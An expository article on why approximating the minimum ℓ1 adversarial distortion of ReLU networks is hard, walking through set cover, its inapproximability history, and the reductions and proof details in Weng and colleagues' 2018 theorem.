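# Set cover and the hardness of approximating the minimum adversarial distortion of ReLU networks

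## Minimum adversarial distortion, set cover and the 2018 theorem

The minimum adversarial distortion of a classifier at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the classifier's decision. Machine-learning researchers use it as a measure of robustness. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but label it differently after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

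Computing the minimum adversarial distortion exactly is hard for ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, and approximating it can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the case where distortion is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n on every network with n neurons. Their proof starts from set cover, the much older problem of covering a list of elements with as few sets as possible.

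### Networks, distortion and certified bounds

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network processes its input in layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer plus a constant, without max(0, z) applied. Conventions for counting depth vary, and what Weng and colleagues call a 2-layer network has one hidden layer.

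For the theory a single output F is enough. A classifier with several classes computes one score per class, and subtracting the score of the correct class from the score of a wrong one gives a number that is positive exactly when the wrong class wins. Fix an input x, the query point, with F(x) ≤ 0. An adversarial example is an input y with F(y) > 0, and the minimum adversarial distortion is

r0 = inf { ‖y − x‖ : F(y) > 0 }.

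The definition needs an infimum because F is continuous. F equals zero on the boundary of the region where the decision flips, so adversarial examples can be arbitrarily close to that boundary but cannot lie on it.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. Some work also uses ℓ0, which counts the changed coordinates and is not strictly a norm. The choice of norm affects r0 even for a network with one hidden unit, such as F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1 with the query point (0, 0). An adversarial example needs x₁ + x₂ > 1. In ℓ1, r0 is 1, however the change is divided between the two coordinates. In ℓ2, an even split makes the change smallest, and r0 is about 0.71. In ℓ∞, r0 is 0.5.

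Finding r0 means searching an infinite set of inputs, so in practice people settle for bounds on it. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance R, then r0 ≤ R. If a verifier proves that no adversarial example lies within distance r, then r0 ≥ r, and r is called a certified lower bound. Zero is always a valid lower bound but tells us nothing, so it matters how far below r0 a bound may lie. The approximation ratio α = r0/r measures this, and it equals 1 when the bound is exact. An algorithm has a guaranteed ratio α if r0/r is at most α for every network and query point, where α may grow with the size of the network.

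### Exact verification before 2018

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of those whose yes answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be reduced to it, meaning translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

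The yes-or-no form of the robustness problem is to decide whether some y within distance r of x has F(y) > 0. A method that does this for every r can also approximate r0 by binary search. The problem is in NP because a yes answer has a short proof, the list of hidden units that are switched on at y. The list fixes each unit as either zero or a weighted sum, which makes the network linear, so linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a suitable y exists. Finding the right list is difficult because there can be up to 2ⁿ of them for n units.

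The problem was also known to be NP-hard by 2017. Katz and four co-authors proved verification of ReLU networks NP-complete in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an exact verifier. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, gave a related result, that finding the worst-case perturbation of an input is NP-hard when a deep network uses ReLUs. They used it to argue for smooth activation functions, which make a penalised version of the search tractable if only moderate robustness is required. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give a more general result. They define a logical language for properties of networks, which can express robustness in ℓ1 distance (which the notes call Manhattan distance), and show that deciding purely existential statements about ReLU networks, such as "there is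 an adversarial example near x", is NP-complete.

The problem was also hard in practice. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could take a few hours to check a single input on a network with 300 hidden neurons.

### From exact hardness to gaps

This leaves open whether a good approximation can be computed efficiently, because some NP-hard problems are easy to approximate. MAX-CUT, for example, asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm gets within a factor of 2. It goes through the nodes in any order and puts each one in the group that contains fewer of its already placed neighbours. At least half of the edges from each new node to those neighbours then run between the groups, so the final division cuts at least half of all edges. The optimum can't cut more than all the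 edges, so the result is at least half the optimum.

Ruling out approximation requires a reduction that creates a gap. For a minimisation problem, the gap problem with ratio α is to distinguish instances whose optimum is at most t from instances whose optimum is above αt, given a promise that every instance is one or the other. An algorithm that always returns a feasible value within a factor α of the optimum solves the gap problem. Its value is at most αt on the first kind of instance and above αt on the second, since a feasible value is never below the optimum. So if the gap problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm with ratio α would imply P = NP.

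An ordinary NP-hardness proof rarely gives such a gap. It may map satisfiable formulas to instances with optimum t and unsatisfiable ones to instances with optimum t + 1, which an approximation algorithm cannot distinguish when t is large. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, proved in the 1990s, provides the larger gaps needed. It translates a logical formula into a list of tests, each reading only a constant number of bits of a proposed proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test; otherwise, every proof fails at least half of them.

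### Set cover and the greedy algorithm

An instance of set cover consists of a universe of n elements and d subsets that together contain all of them. The task is to find the fewest subsets whose union is the whole universe. The size of the smallest cover is t0. Deciding whether a cover of a given size exists is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp showed to be NP-complete in 1972.

In the universe {1, 2, 3} with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, no single set covers every element but any two do, so t0 = 2. A fractional cover, which may use part of a set, can have a smaller total weight. Giving each set weight ½ covers every element, because each element lies in exactly two sets and receives ½ + ½ = 1, and the total weight is 1.5. No smaller total is possible. Each element needs a total weight of at least 1 from the sets that contain it, and adding up these three requirements counts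 every set twice, so twice the total weight must be at least 3. For any instance, a minimum fractional cover is the solution of a linear program and can be computed in polynomial time. Its total weight never exceeds t0, because a whole cover is a special case of a fractional one.

The best-known approximation algorithm is greedy. It repeatedly takes the set that contains the most uncovered elements until every element is covered. It finds the optimum on the three-element example, where it takes any two sets, but can miss it on others. Suppose 14 elements are arranged in two rows of seven, and the available sets are the two rows and three blocks of columns, which contain the first four columns (8 elements), the next two (4 elements) and the last one (2 elements). The two rows form a cover. The greedy algorithm instead takes the block of 8 because a row has only 7 elements, then the block of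 4 because each row has only 3 uncovered elements left, and then the block of 2, so it uses three sets. In larger versions of this example, the optimum stays at 2 while the size of the greedy cover grows with the logarithm of n.

The greedy algorithm never does much worse than that. Suppose that t0 sets cover the universe. At any stage these sets also cover the remaining elements, so one of them contains at least a fraction 1/t0 of those elements, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After k steps at most n(1 − 1/t0)ᵏ elements remain, which is less than n·e^(−k/t0). Once k reaches t0 ln n, this bound is at most 1, so no elements remain. The greedy cover therefore has at most about t0 ln n sets, and the ratio is at most about ln n.

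### The matching hardness results

Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm does better took about twenty years. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) presents most of the steps in common notation. Lund and Yannakakis supplied the basic approach. They start with a logical formula and a game in which a verifier asks one question to each of two provers who cannot communicate. If the formula is satisfiable, the provers have a strategy that always passes; otherwise, every strategy nearly always fails. The set-cover instance has a set for each possible answer to each question, and a block of elements for each random choice the verifier might make. Two sets with compatible answers cover a block completely, but covering it without a compatible pair takes many sets. A satisfiable formula therefore gives a cover with one set per question, while an unsatisfiable one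 forces every cover to include many different answers to the same questions.

Later work improved the game, the blocks or both. Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell used four provers. Raz showed that playing a two-prover game many times in parallel reduces the chance of cheating exponentially, which weakened the assumption required for the plan. Naor, Schulman and Srinivasan found an efficient way to build the blocks without randomness. Feige used k provers and blocks with many different partitions into k parts, and reached the greedy algorithm's factor. But his reduction repeats its game about log log n times, which makes the instance slightly larger than polynomial, so the result requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Raz and Safra had obtained a logarithmic factor with a small constant, assuming only P ≠ NP, and Alon, Moshkovitz and Safra raised the constant. Moshkovitz then adapted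 Feige's reduction to start from a broader class of games, and obtained the full factor under an additional conjecture.

Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, removed the need for the conjecture. They proved that parallel repetition still works on a class of games that are already very hard to win, which nobody had known. They could therefore start from a strong game due to Moshkovitz and Raz and repeat it only a constant number of times, which keeps the reduction polynomial.

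| Work | Year | Assumption | Ratio ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell | 1993 | P ≠ NP | any constant |
| Lund and Yannakakis | 1994 | NP has problems that need more than n^(polylog n) time | c log₂ n for c < ¼ |
| Naor, Schulman and Srinivasan, with Raz's theorem | 1995 | NP has problems that need more than n^(O(log log n)) time | c log₂ n for c < ½ (about 0.72 ln n) |
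| Raz and Safra | 1997 | P ≠ NP | c ln n for some small c |
| Feige | 1998 | NP has problems that need more than n^(O(log log n)) time | c ln n for every c < 1 |
| Alon, Moshkovitz and Safra | 2006 | P ≠ NP | c ln n for a larger c, still below 1 |
| Moshkovitz | 2012 | P ≠ NP and the projection games conjecture | c ln n for every c < 1 |
| Dinur and Steurer | 2013 | P ≠ NP | c ln n for every c < 1 |

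Weng and colleagues cite three of these works for the threshold they use: Raz and Safra, Alon and co-authors, and Dinur and Steurer. Only Dinur and Steurer's result gives the constant 1 under P ≠ NP, so the 0.99 ln n in Weng and colleagues' abstract depends on it.

### How many sets the hard instances have

When a reduction turns a set cover instance into a network, the number of sets d matters as much as the number of elements n, because the network may need neurons for both. The neuron count affects the constant in the hardness factor. If a reduction turned n elements into a network with n² neurons, the logarithm of the neuron count would be 2 ln n, so a hardness factor of ln n would be only half the logarithm of the neuron count.

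The instances of Dinur and Steurer are very lopsided in this respect. They start from a game of size n₁ in which each question to the first player is linked to D questions to the second. For each question to the first player, they create a block of m = n₁ᴰ elements and many partitions of the block into D parts, one partition per possible answer. The D parts of any one partition cover the block. Parts from different partitions overlap like random sets, each covering about a fraction 1/D of what is left, so about D ln m of them are needed, by the same arithmetic as in the greedy algorithm. The extra factor of ln m is the source of the logarithm in the gap, which is a factor of (1 − 4/D) ln m for the whole instance.

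For this to be close to the logarithm of the universe size, each block must be much larger than the number of blocks. Setting m = n₁ᴰ achieves that, since ln n is then at most (1 + 1/D) ln m. There is one set for each combination of a question to the second player and an answer, which gives at most about n₁² sets, so d is at most about n^(2/D). A factor of 0.5 ln n requires D to be about 9, and d is then at most roughly n^0.22. A factor of 0.99 ln n requires D to be about 500, and d is then at most n^0.004. Feige's instances, in the version that Melder presents, also have large blocks of elements and one set per prover, question and answer.

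So adding d to the neuron count hardly changes its logarithm, which helps the 2018 proof. With the same parameters, the networks it constructs for 0.99 ln n have very few inputs, one per set, compared with their number of hidden units. This makes them very different from an image classifier with hundreds of inputs and a few thousand neurons.

### What the theorem states

Weng and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum ℓ1 adversarial distortion of ReLU networks with n hidden neurons and arbitrary fixed weights within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) goes to zero as n grows. The appendix puts the problem in gap form: for an approximation factor α, an algorithm must distinguish networks with an adversarial example within distance r from networks with none within distance αr. The proof, which uses set cover at the suggestion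 of Aviad Rubinstein, builds a network from a set-cover instance so that adversarial examples with small distortion correspond to small covers.

The theorem, the formal definitions and the proof cover only the ℓ1 norm. This restriction is easy to miss because the paper defines the approximation ratio for a general ℓp norm just before the theorem, and one sentence of its introduction gives the 0.99 ln n result without naming a norm.

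The o(1) in the theorem is safest read as meaning that approximation within (1 − ε) ln n is hard for each fixed ε > 0. Dinur and Steurer prove the set cover result separately for each such ε, using a reduction that takes time n^(O(1/ε)), which would no longer be polynomial if ε shrank as n grew. The theorem is also asymptotic and concerns the worst case. For 10,000 neurons ln n is about 9.2, and for a million about 13.8, but the theorem gives no bound for networks of any particular size. It also leaves open whether some algorithm achieves a factor of ln n or a multiple of it, which later papers rule out for some networks.

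A corollary replaces P ≠ NP with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3SAT (the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals per clause) takes exponential time in the worst case. Weng and colleagues conclude that, under this hypothesis, there is a fixed constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm running in time 2^(o(nᶜ)) can achieve the approximation factor. The constant probably has to depend on the factor. For set cover, Dinur and Steurer show, under a similar assumption, that achieving a factor of (1 − ε) ln n takes time 2^(n^Θ(ε)), and that this much time is enough. The lower bound on running time inherited from set cover therefore gets weaker as the factor approaches ln n.

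The two problems still differ in the type of bound their algorithms return. An approximation algorithm for set cover returns an upper bound on t0, since any cover it finds is at least as large as the smallest one, while a robustness verifier returns a lower bound on r0. Proposition A.5 of the same paper shows that this difference does not affect the hardness. Suppose an algorithm returns t_L with t0/α ≤ t_L ≤ t0. Then αt_L lies between t0 and αt0, so it is an upper bound with the same ratio. Dividing by α turns an upper bound into a lower bound in the same way. In the three-element example, where t0 = 2, the fractional cover gives the lower bound 1.5, which is within a factor of 4/3 of t0, and multiplying it by 4/3 gives the upper bound 2.

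The argument applies unchanged to r0. It converts only the number, because multiplying a certified radius by α does not produce an adversarial example. It also needs an α proved in advance for all networks, so the theorem does not cover verifiers that lack such an α, even if their bounds are close on the networks people test.

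## The network with yes-or-no inputs

Before proving their theorem for real inputs, Weng and colleagues prove a simpler version, Theorem A.12 in their appendix, for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. An adversarial change can then only flip inputs between these two values. The simpler theorem rules out the same approximation factor under the same assumption, and the network in its proof is small enough to check by hand.

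### From sets to a network

Take a set cover instance with n elements and d sets. The network has one input uⱼ for each set, where 1 means choosing the set and 0 means leaving it out. It also has one hidden unit for each element, connected to the inputs whose sets contain that element. Let sᵢ be the sum of those inputs. Element i then gets the value

vᵢ = 1 − max(0, 1 − sᵢ),

and the output is

F(u) = max(0, v₁ + … + vₙ − n + 1).

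With 0/1 inputs, sᵢ is the number of chosen sets that contain element i. If sᵢ is 0, max(0, 1 − sᵢ) is 1 and vᵢ is 0. If sᵢ is at least 1, max(0, 1 − sᵢ) is 0 and vᵢ is 1. The vᵢ therefore add up to the number of covered elements. Subtracting n − 1 leaves 1 if every element is covered, and 0 or less otherwise. So F is 1 when the chosen sets form a cover and 0 when they don't.

The query point is the all-zero input, which corresponds to choosing no sets and has F = 0. Its ℓ1 distance to any other 0/1 input is the number of ones in that input, which is the number of chosen sets. The minimum distortion is therefore t0, the size of the smallest cover.

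In the gap form of the problem, this gives the two claims that the proof needs:

- **Completeness.** Suppose some cover has at most r sets. Setting the inputs of those sets to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an adversarial example within distance r.
- **Soundness.** Suppose every cover has more than αr sets. An input within distance αr of the query point chooses at most αr sets, so it can't choose a cover, and F is 0 there.

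Weng and colleagues state both claims without proof. In the soundness claim, they mistakenly call the size t in the assumption and r in the conclusion, but the claim is correct if both letters stand for the same number.

The translation takes polynomial time, because the network has at most dn connections between inputs and hidden units. It preserves the ratio α exactly and uses n hidden units regardless of the number of sets, so the set cover threshold carries over unchanged. Counting the final max as one more unit makes no difference for large n. For networks built this way, the threshold is the best possible, because an algorithm can recover the sets from the connections and run the greedy algorithm, which gets within a factor of about ln n of the optimum.

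In the three-element example, u₁, u₂ and u₃ stand for the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The sums are s₁ = u₁ + u₃, s₂ = u₁ + u₂ and s₃ = u₂ + u₃.

| Chosen sets | Input | v₁, v₂, v₃ | F | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| all three | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

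The other single sets and pairs behave in the same way by symmetry, so the minimum distortion is 2, the same as t0.

### The same problem as a form of explanation

This problem also arises in research on explaining classifiers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to reject papers, and an author who asks for the smallest change that would get a paper accepted. With yes-or-no features, this means flipping the fewest inputs. They prove that deciding whether k flips are enough is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

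They show that the problem is easy for a perceptron, which has no hidden layers. Flipping an input moves the weighted sum by a fixed amount, so it is enough to rank the inputs by that amount and try flipping the top k. A hidden layer makes this ranking unreliable because the effect of one flip can depend on the others. In the three-element example, choosing {2, 3} first covers two new elements, but choosing it after {1, 2} covers only one.

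Barceló and colleagues start their proof from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. Vertex cover is set cover with nodes as sets and edges as elements, so each element lies in exactly two sets. The three-element example is vertex cover on a triangle.

Vertex cover is enough to show that exact computation is hard, but it can't give a logarithmic hardness factor, because a simple algorithm always finds a cover at most twice the optimal size. The algorithm repeatedly picks an edge with neither end chosen and chooses both ends. The edges it picks share no nodes, and any cover must contain at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice the optimum. To get a factor of ln n, Weng and colleagues need set cover instances in which elements lie in many sets.

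### What changes with real inputs

Weng and colleagues use a different network for real inputs but don't explain why the simpler one fails there. It fails because, if uⱼ can be any real number, then vᵢ = min(1, sᵢ), so an element that receives ½ from each of two sets counts as fully covered.

The shortage of element i is max(0, 1 − sᵢ). Before the final max, the output is 1 minus the total shortage, so an input is adversarial exactly when the total shortage is below 1. With 0/1 inputs, each shortage is 0 or 1, so a total below 1 means that every element is covered. With real inputs, the total can be below 1 even if every element has a small shortage or a single element has a large one.

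Completeness still holds after this change, since a cover still gives an adversarial example at distance t0. Soundness fails, as the three-element example shows. If every input equals a, where a is at most ½, each sum is 2a and the total shortage is 3(1 − 2a), which is below 1 when a exceeds ⅓. The ℓ1 distance is 3a, so there are adversarial examples at distances just above 1.

No input does better. The shortages add up to at least 3 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃), which equals 3 − 2(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) because the three sums together count each input twice. A total shortage below 1 therefore requires u₁ + u₂ + u₃ > 1. The infimum is exactly 1, half its value with 0/1 inputs.

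The change doesn't have to be spread evenly either. The input (1, 0.01, 0) represents choosing all of {1, 2} and a hundredth of {2, 3}. Element 3 has a shortage of 0.99 and the other two have none, so this input is adversarial at distance 1.01.

### Why concavity makes the distortion computable

A function is concave if its value at any point between two inputs is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at those inputs. The minimum of two linear functions is concave, so each min(1, sᵢ) is concave. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the output before the final max is concave. The final max breaks concavity but doesn't affect which inputs have a positive output, so we can ignore it.

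The adversarial region is therefore convex, so if two inputs are adversarial, every input on the line between them is too. Finding r0 means finding the distance from the query point to this one region. A general ReLU network can have many separate adversarial regions, and an algorithm may have to search through them.

For this network, a linear program finds the distance. Its variables are the inputs uⱼ and a number zᵢ for the shortage of each element:

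minimise u₁ + … + u_d

subject to zᵢ ≥ 1 − sᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every element i, z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ 1, and uⱼ ≥ 0 for every set j.

Three details need checking:

- The program leaves out negative inputs. Replacing a negative input with zero makes the change smaller and can't increase any shortage, so this loses nothing.
- The program allows zᵢ to be larger than the true shortage. That only uses up more of the allowed total of 1, so it can't lower the optimum.
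- The program allows a total shortage of exactly 1, where F is still zero. Moving slightly from such a point towards the all-ones input, which has no shortage, brings the total below 1. The minimum of the program is therefore the infimum r0.

The program has only d + n variables, so an algorithm can compute r0 exactly in polynomial time for these networks when their inputs are real-valued. Theorem A.12 does not cover the real-valued case.

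*Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced networks whose weights are constrained to make the output a convex function of the inputs, which allows efficient optimisation over those inputs. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) explains that, with ReLUs, the weights after the first layer must be non-negative, because max(0, z) and sums with non-negative weights both preserve convexity. The total shortage is a network of this type, because its negative weights are in the first layer, where they are allowed, and its output adds the hidden units with weight 1.

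The standard exact method for a general ReLU network, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses a 0/1 variable for each hidden unit to record whether the unit is on. Optimisation with such variables is NP-hard. In a convex network, two inequalities can replace each max, as they do for zᵢ above, which removes the 0/1 variables. Liu and colleagues point out that this replacement isn't always exact, because some problems don't penalise values of zᵢ that are too large. Here, the limit on the total shortage penalises them.

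### Why the answer is 1 and not 1.5

Fractional covers also allow partial choices, so one might expect the network's distortion in the three-element example to equal the weight of the minimum fractional cover, which is 1.5.

The difference comes from the output threshold. A fractional cover leaves no shortage, while the network accepts any total shortage below 1. Partial choices reduce the distance from 2 to 1.5, and the permitted shortage reduces it further to 1.

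A stricter threshold removes only the second reduction. Suppose the output before the final max is δ minus the total shortage, for some δ between 0 and 1. With 0/1 inputs, this output is still positive exactly when the input is a cover. With real inputs, the infimum in the example becomes 1.5 − δ/2, which approaches 1.5, not 2, as δ shrinks.

The original threshold doesn't matter much on large instances. Any adversarial input without negative coordinates becomes a fractional cover if we add each element's shortage to the weight of one set that contains it, and the total added weight is below 1. So r0 is at most the weight of the minimum fractional cover, and at most 1 below it.

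Partial choices can have a much worse effect than this. The three-element example is the smallest useful member of a well-known family. For a whole number k, label both the elements and the sets with the strings of k bits that aren't all zero. A set contains an element if their two strings share a 1 in an odd number of positions. The k sets whose strings have a single 1 cover everything. Fewer than k sets always miss an element, because fewer than k homogeneous linear equations mod 2 in k bits have a solution other than all zeros. The smallest cover therefore has t0 = k sets.

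Each set contains 2^(k−1) elements, and each element lies in 2^(k−1) sets. The counting argument used for three elements gives a minimum fractional cover of n/2^(k−1) and a real-input distortion of (n − 1)/2^(k−1), where n = 2ᵏ − 1.

| k | Elements | Distortion with 0/1 inputs (t0) | Minimum fractional cover | Distortion with real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
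| 5 | 31 | 5 | 1.938 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 | 1.996 |

For the same network weights, the distortion grows with the logarithm of n if the inputs must be 0 or 1, but stays below 2 if real inputs are allowed.

### Ruling out partial choices

A proof for real inputs therefore needs a network that stops a fraction of a set, such as ⅓ or ½, from counting toward a cover. The network's adversarial region must be non-convex, because a convex region that contains the inputs for two different covers also contains their midpoint, where each set that belongs to only one of the covers is half chosen.

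This is easy to get wrong. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found such an error in the proof by Katz and co-authors that verification is NP-complete. That proof translates a logical formula into a network, with a unit 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for each clause. This is the same unit as in the set cover network, and it too works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. To enforce that, Katz and co-authors attached a small circuit to each input x,

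max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1),

and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that an x between 0 and 1 would meet this condition only if it was within ε of 0 or 1. But for small ε the circuit gives 0 at x = 2ε, which also meets it. Sälzer and Lange note that for any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 does.

The replacement is max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½. It is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out every partial choice.

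The robustness problem can't require inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. Its only condition on the output is F(y) > 0, and F is continuous, so if a 0/1 input is adversarial, all inputs close enough to it are adversarial too. A network can still exclude values such as ⅓ and ½. Weng and colleagues do this with a rounding gate, a small ReLU circuit that makes an input count as chosen only when it is close to 1. Their proof has to allow for the resulting small difference between distance and cover size.

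## The network with real inputs

Weng and colleagues state the hardness result for real inputs as Theorem A.15 in their appendix and restate it as Theorem 3.1 in the main text. The network for this version still has one input per set and one value per element, but it passes each input through a rounding gate and then takes maxima and minima where the simpler network took sums.

### Gates, maxima and a minimum

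Take a set cover instance with n elements and d sets, where d is at least 2, and let δ = 1/d. The rounding gate for input uⱼ is

tⱼ = −max(0, δ − uⱼ) + max(0, uⱼ − 1 + δ).

The first term is nonzero only when the input is below δ, and the second only when it is above 1 − δ. Between δ and 1 − δ, the gate is zero.

| Input u | Gate value t | Example with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | u − δ, which is below −δ | u = −0.5 gives −0.83 |
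| 0 to δ | u − δ, rising from −δ to 0 | u = 0 gives −0.33 |
| δ to 1 − δ | 0 | u = 0.5 gives 0 |
| 1 − δ to 1 | u − (1 − δ), rising from 0 to δ | u = 1 gives 0.33 |
| above 1 | u − (1 − δ), which is above δ | u = 1.5 gives 0.83 |

The gate is therefore positive exactly when u > 1 − 1/d.

Each element takes the largest gate value among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all elements:

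vᵢ = max { tⱼ : set j contains element i },  F(u) = min { v₁, …, vₙ }.

The minimum is positive only if every vᵢ is positive, and vᵢ is positive only if some set containing element i has an input above 1 − 1/d. So F(u) > 0 exactly when the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d form a cover. The query point is again the all-zero input, where every gate outputs −δ and F = −δ.

In the three-element example, u₁, u₂ and u₃ again stand for {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The output is the minimum of max(t₁, t₃), max(t₁, t₂) and max(t₂, t₃).

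| Input | Gate values | F | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| (1, 0.01, 0) | 0.33, −0.32, −0.33 | −0.32 | 1.01 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.35) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.03, 0.03, −0.33 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, −0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

The second, third and fourth inputs are all adversarial for the simpler network when it accepts real numbers, but none is adversarial for this network because none has two coordinates above ⅔.

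The adversarial region is also no longer convex. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are both adversarial, but F = 0 at their midpoint (½, 1, ½). The linear program for the simpler network therefore doesn't work here.

### Completeness and soundness

The completeness argument is almost the same as before. Suppose some cover has at most r sets, and let their inputs be 1 and all other inputs be 0. Every element then belongs to a set with gate value δ, so F = δ > 0, and the distance from the query point is at most r.

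For soundness, suppose that every cover has more than αr sets. Weng and colleagues show that no adversarial example lies within distance αr(1 − 1/d). If there were one, every element would belong to at least one set with an input above 1 − 1/d. Let Q contain one such set for each element. Then Q is a cover, and each set in it contributes more than 1 − 1/d to the distance. Since the total distance is at most αr(1 − 1/d), Q has fewer than αr sets, which contradicts the assumption.

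The two claims don't quite match the paper's definition of the gap problem. The definition requires that there be no adversarial example within αr, but the soundness claim rules them out only within αr(1 − 1/d). The proof as written therefore gives a gap of α(1 − 1/d) instead of α. This doesn't affect the theorem, because d must grow with n on hard instances. An algorithm can solve set cover by trying all 2ᵈ collections of sets, which takes polynomial time if d is at most a constant times ln n. So 1/d goes to zero and can be included in the o(1) term.

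A second, equally harmless omission is that the soundness claim covers only inputs between 0 and 1, although the problem allows any real input. The paper's description of the gate is also correct only in this range, since it gives the value 0 for inputs below 0 and above 1, where the formula gives something else. The proof requires that a positive gate value imply an input above 1 − 1/d, and the formula guarantees this for every real number. Making an input negative or raising it above 1 increases the distance without covering anything new. For example, (−1, 1, 1) has the same output as (0, 1, 1), F = ⅓, but its distance is 3 instead of 2.

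### The exact distortion

The construction gives more than the two claims. Although Weng and colleagues don't state it, the minimum distortion of their network is exactly

r0 = (1 − 1/d) · t0.

For any adversarial input, the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d form a cover, so there are at least t0 of them and the distance is more than (1 − 1/d)·t0. Setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 − 1/d + η, for a small positive η, and all other inputs to 0 gives an adversarial input at distance (1 − 1/d + η)·t0, which approaches (1 − 1/d)·t0 as η shrinks. The infimum is therefore (1 − 1/d)·t0. It is never attained, because an input at exactly 1 − 1/d has gate value 0.

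In the three-element example, d = 3 and t0 = 2, so r0 = 4/3. The input (0.7, 0.7, 0) is at distance 1.4, just above r0.

The equality removes the small loss in the paper's version. Suppose an algorithm returns a certified lower bound r with r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0. Dividing r by 1 − 1/d gives a number between t0/α and t0, so the same ratio α holds for set cover. The argument depends on the norm because it adds one contribution per chosen set. In ℓ∞, every network of this kind has distortion 1 − 1/d, whatever the size of the smallest cover.

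The instances built from strings of k bits show how much the new network changes. They have as many sets as elements, n = d = 2ᵏ − 1, and their smallest cover has k sets.

| k | Elements | Distortion of the simpler network with real inputs | Distortion of the network with maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.571 |
| 5 | 31 | 1.875 | 4.839 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.996 | 9.990 |

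With maxima, the distortion again grows with the logarithm of n, as the smallest cover does.

### What the rounding gate contributes

The proof also works without the rounding gate, although the paper doesn't mention this. The gate never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to several numbers and then taking the maximum gives the same result as taking the maximum first and then applying the gate. The same is true of minima. The network could therefore replace the d gates at the start with a single gate at the end.

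For each element, consider the largest input among the sets that contain it, and let m(u) be the smallest of these values over all elements. Then F(u) is the gate applied to m(u), and F(u) is positive exactly when m(u) > 1 − 1/d. In the three-element example, m(u) is the second-largest of the three inputs.

Even the final gate is unnecessary. The function m(u) − 1 equals −1 at the query point and is positive if and only if the sets with inputs above 1 form a cover. By the same argument as before, its minimum distortion is exactly t0, without the factor 1 − 1/d.

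The maximum stops partial choices from adding up. If an element belongs to two half-chosen sets, their inputs sum to 1 but their maximum is ½. If sums replace the maxima, as they can in shallower networks, a gate becomes useful again.

The value δ = 1/d isn't essential either, since any δ up to ½ gives r0 = (1 − δ)·t0 and leaves all ratios unchanged. A small δ matters only in the paper's version of the proof, which sets chosen inputs to 1 for completeness but counts them as barely above 1 − δ for soundness.

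### How well an algorithm can do on these networks

As with yes-or-no inputs, an algorithm can match the hardness threshold on these networks by recovering the sets and running the greedy algorithm. If the greedy cover has g sets, r0 is at most (1 − 1/d)·g, because setting the inputs for those sets slightly above 1 − 1/d gives an adversarial example at nearly that distance.

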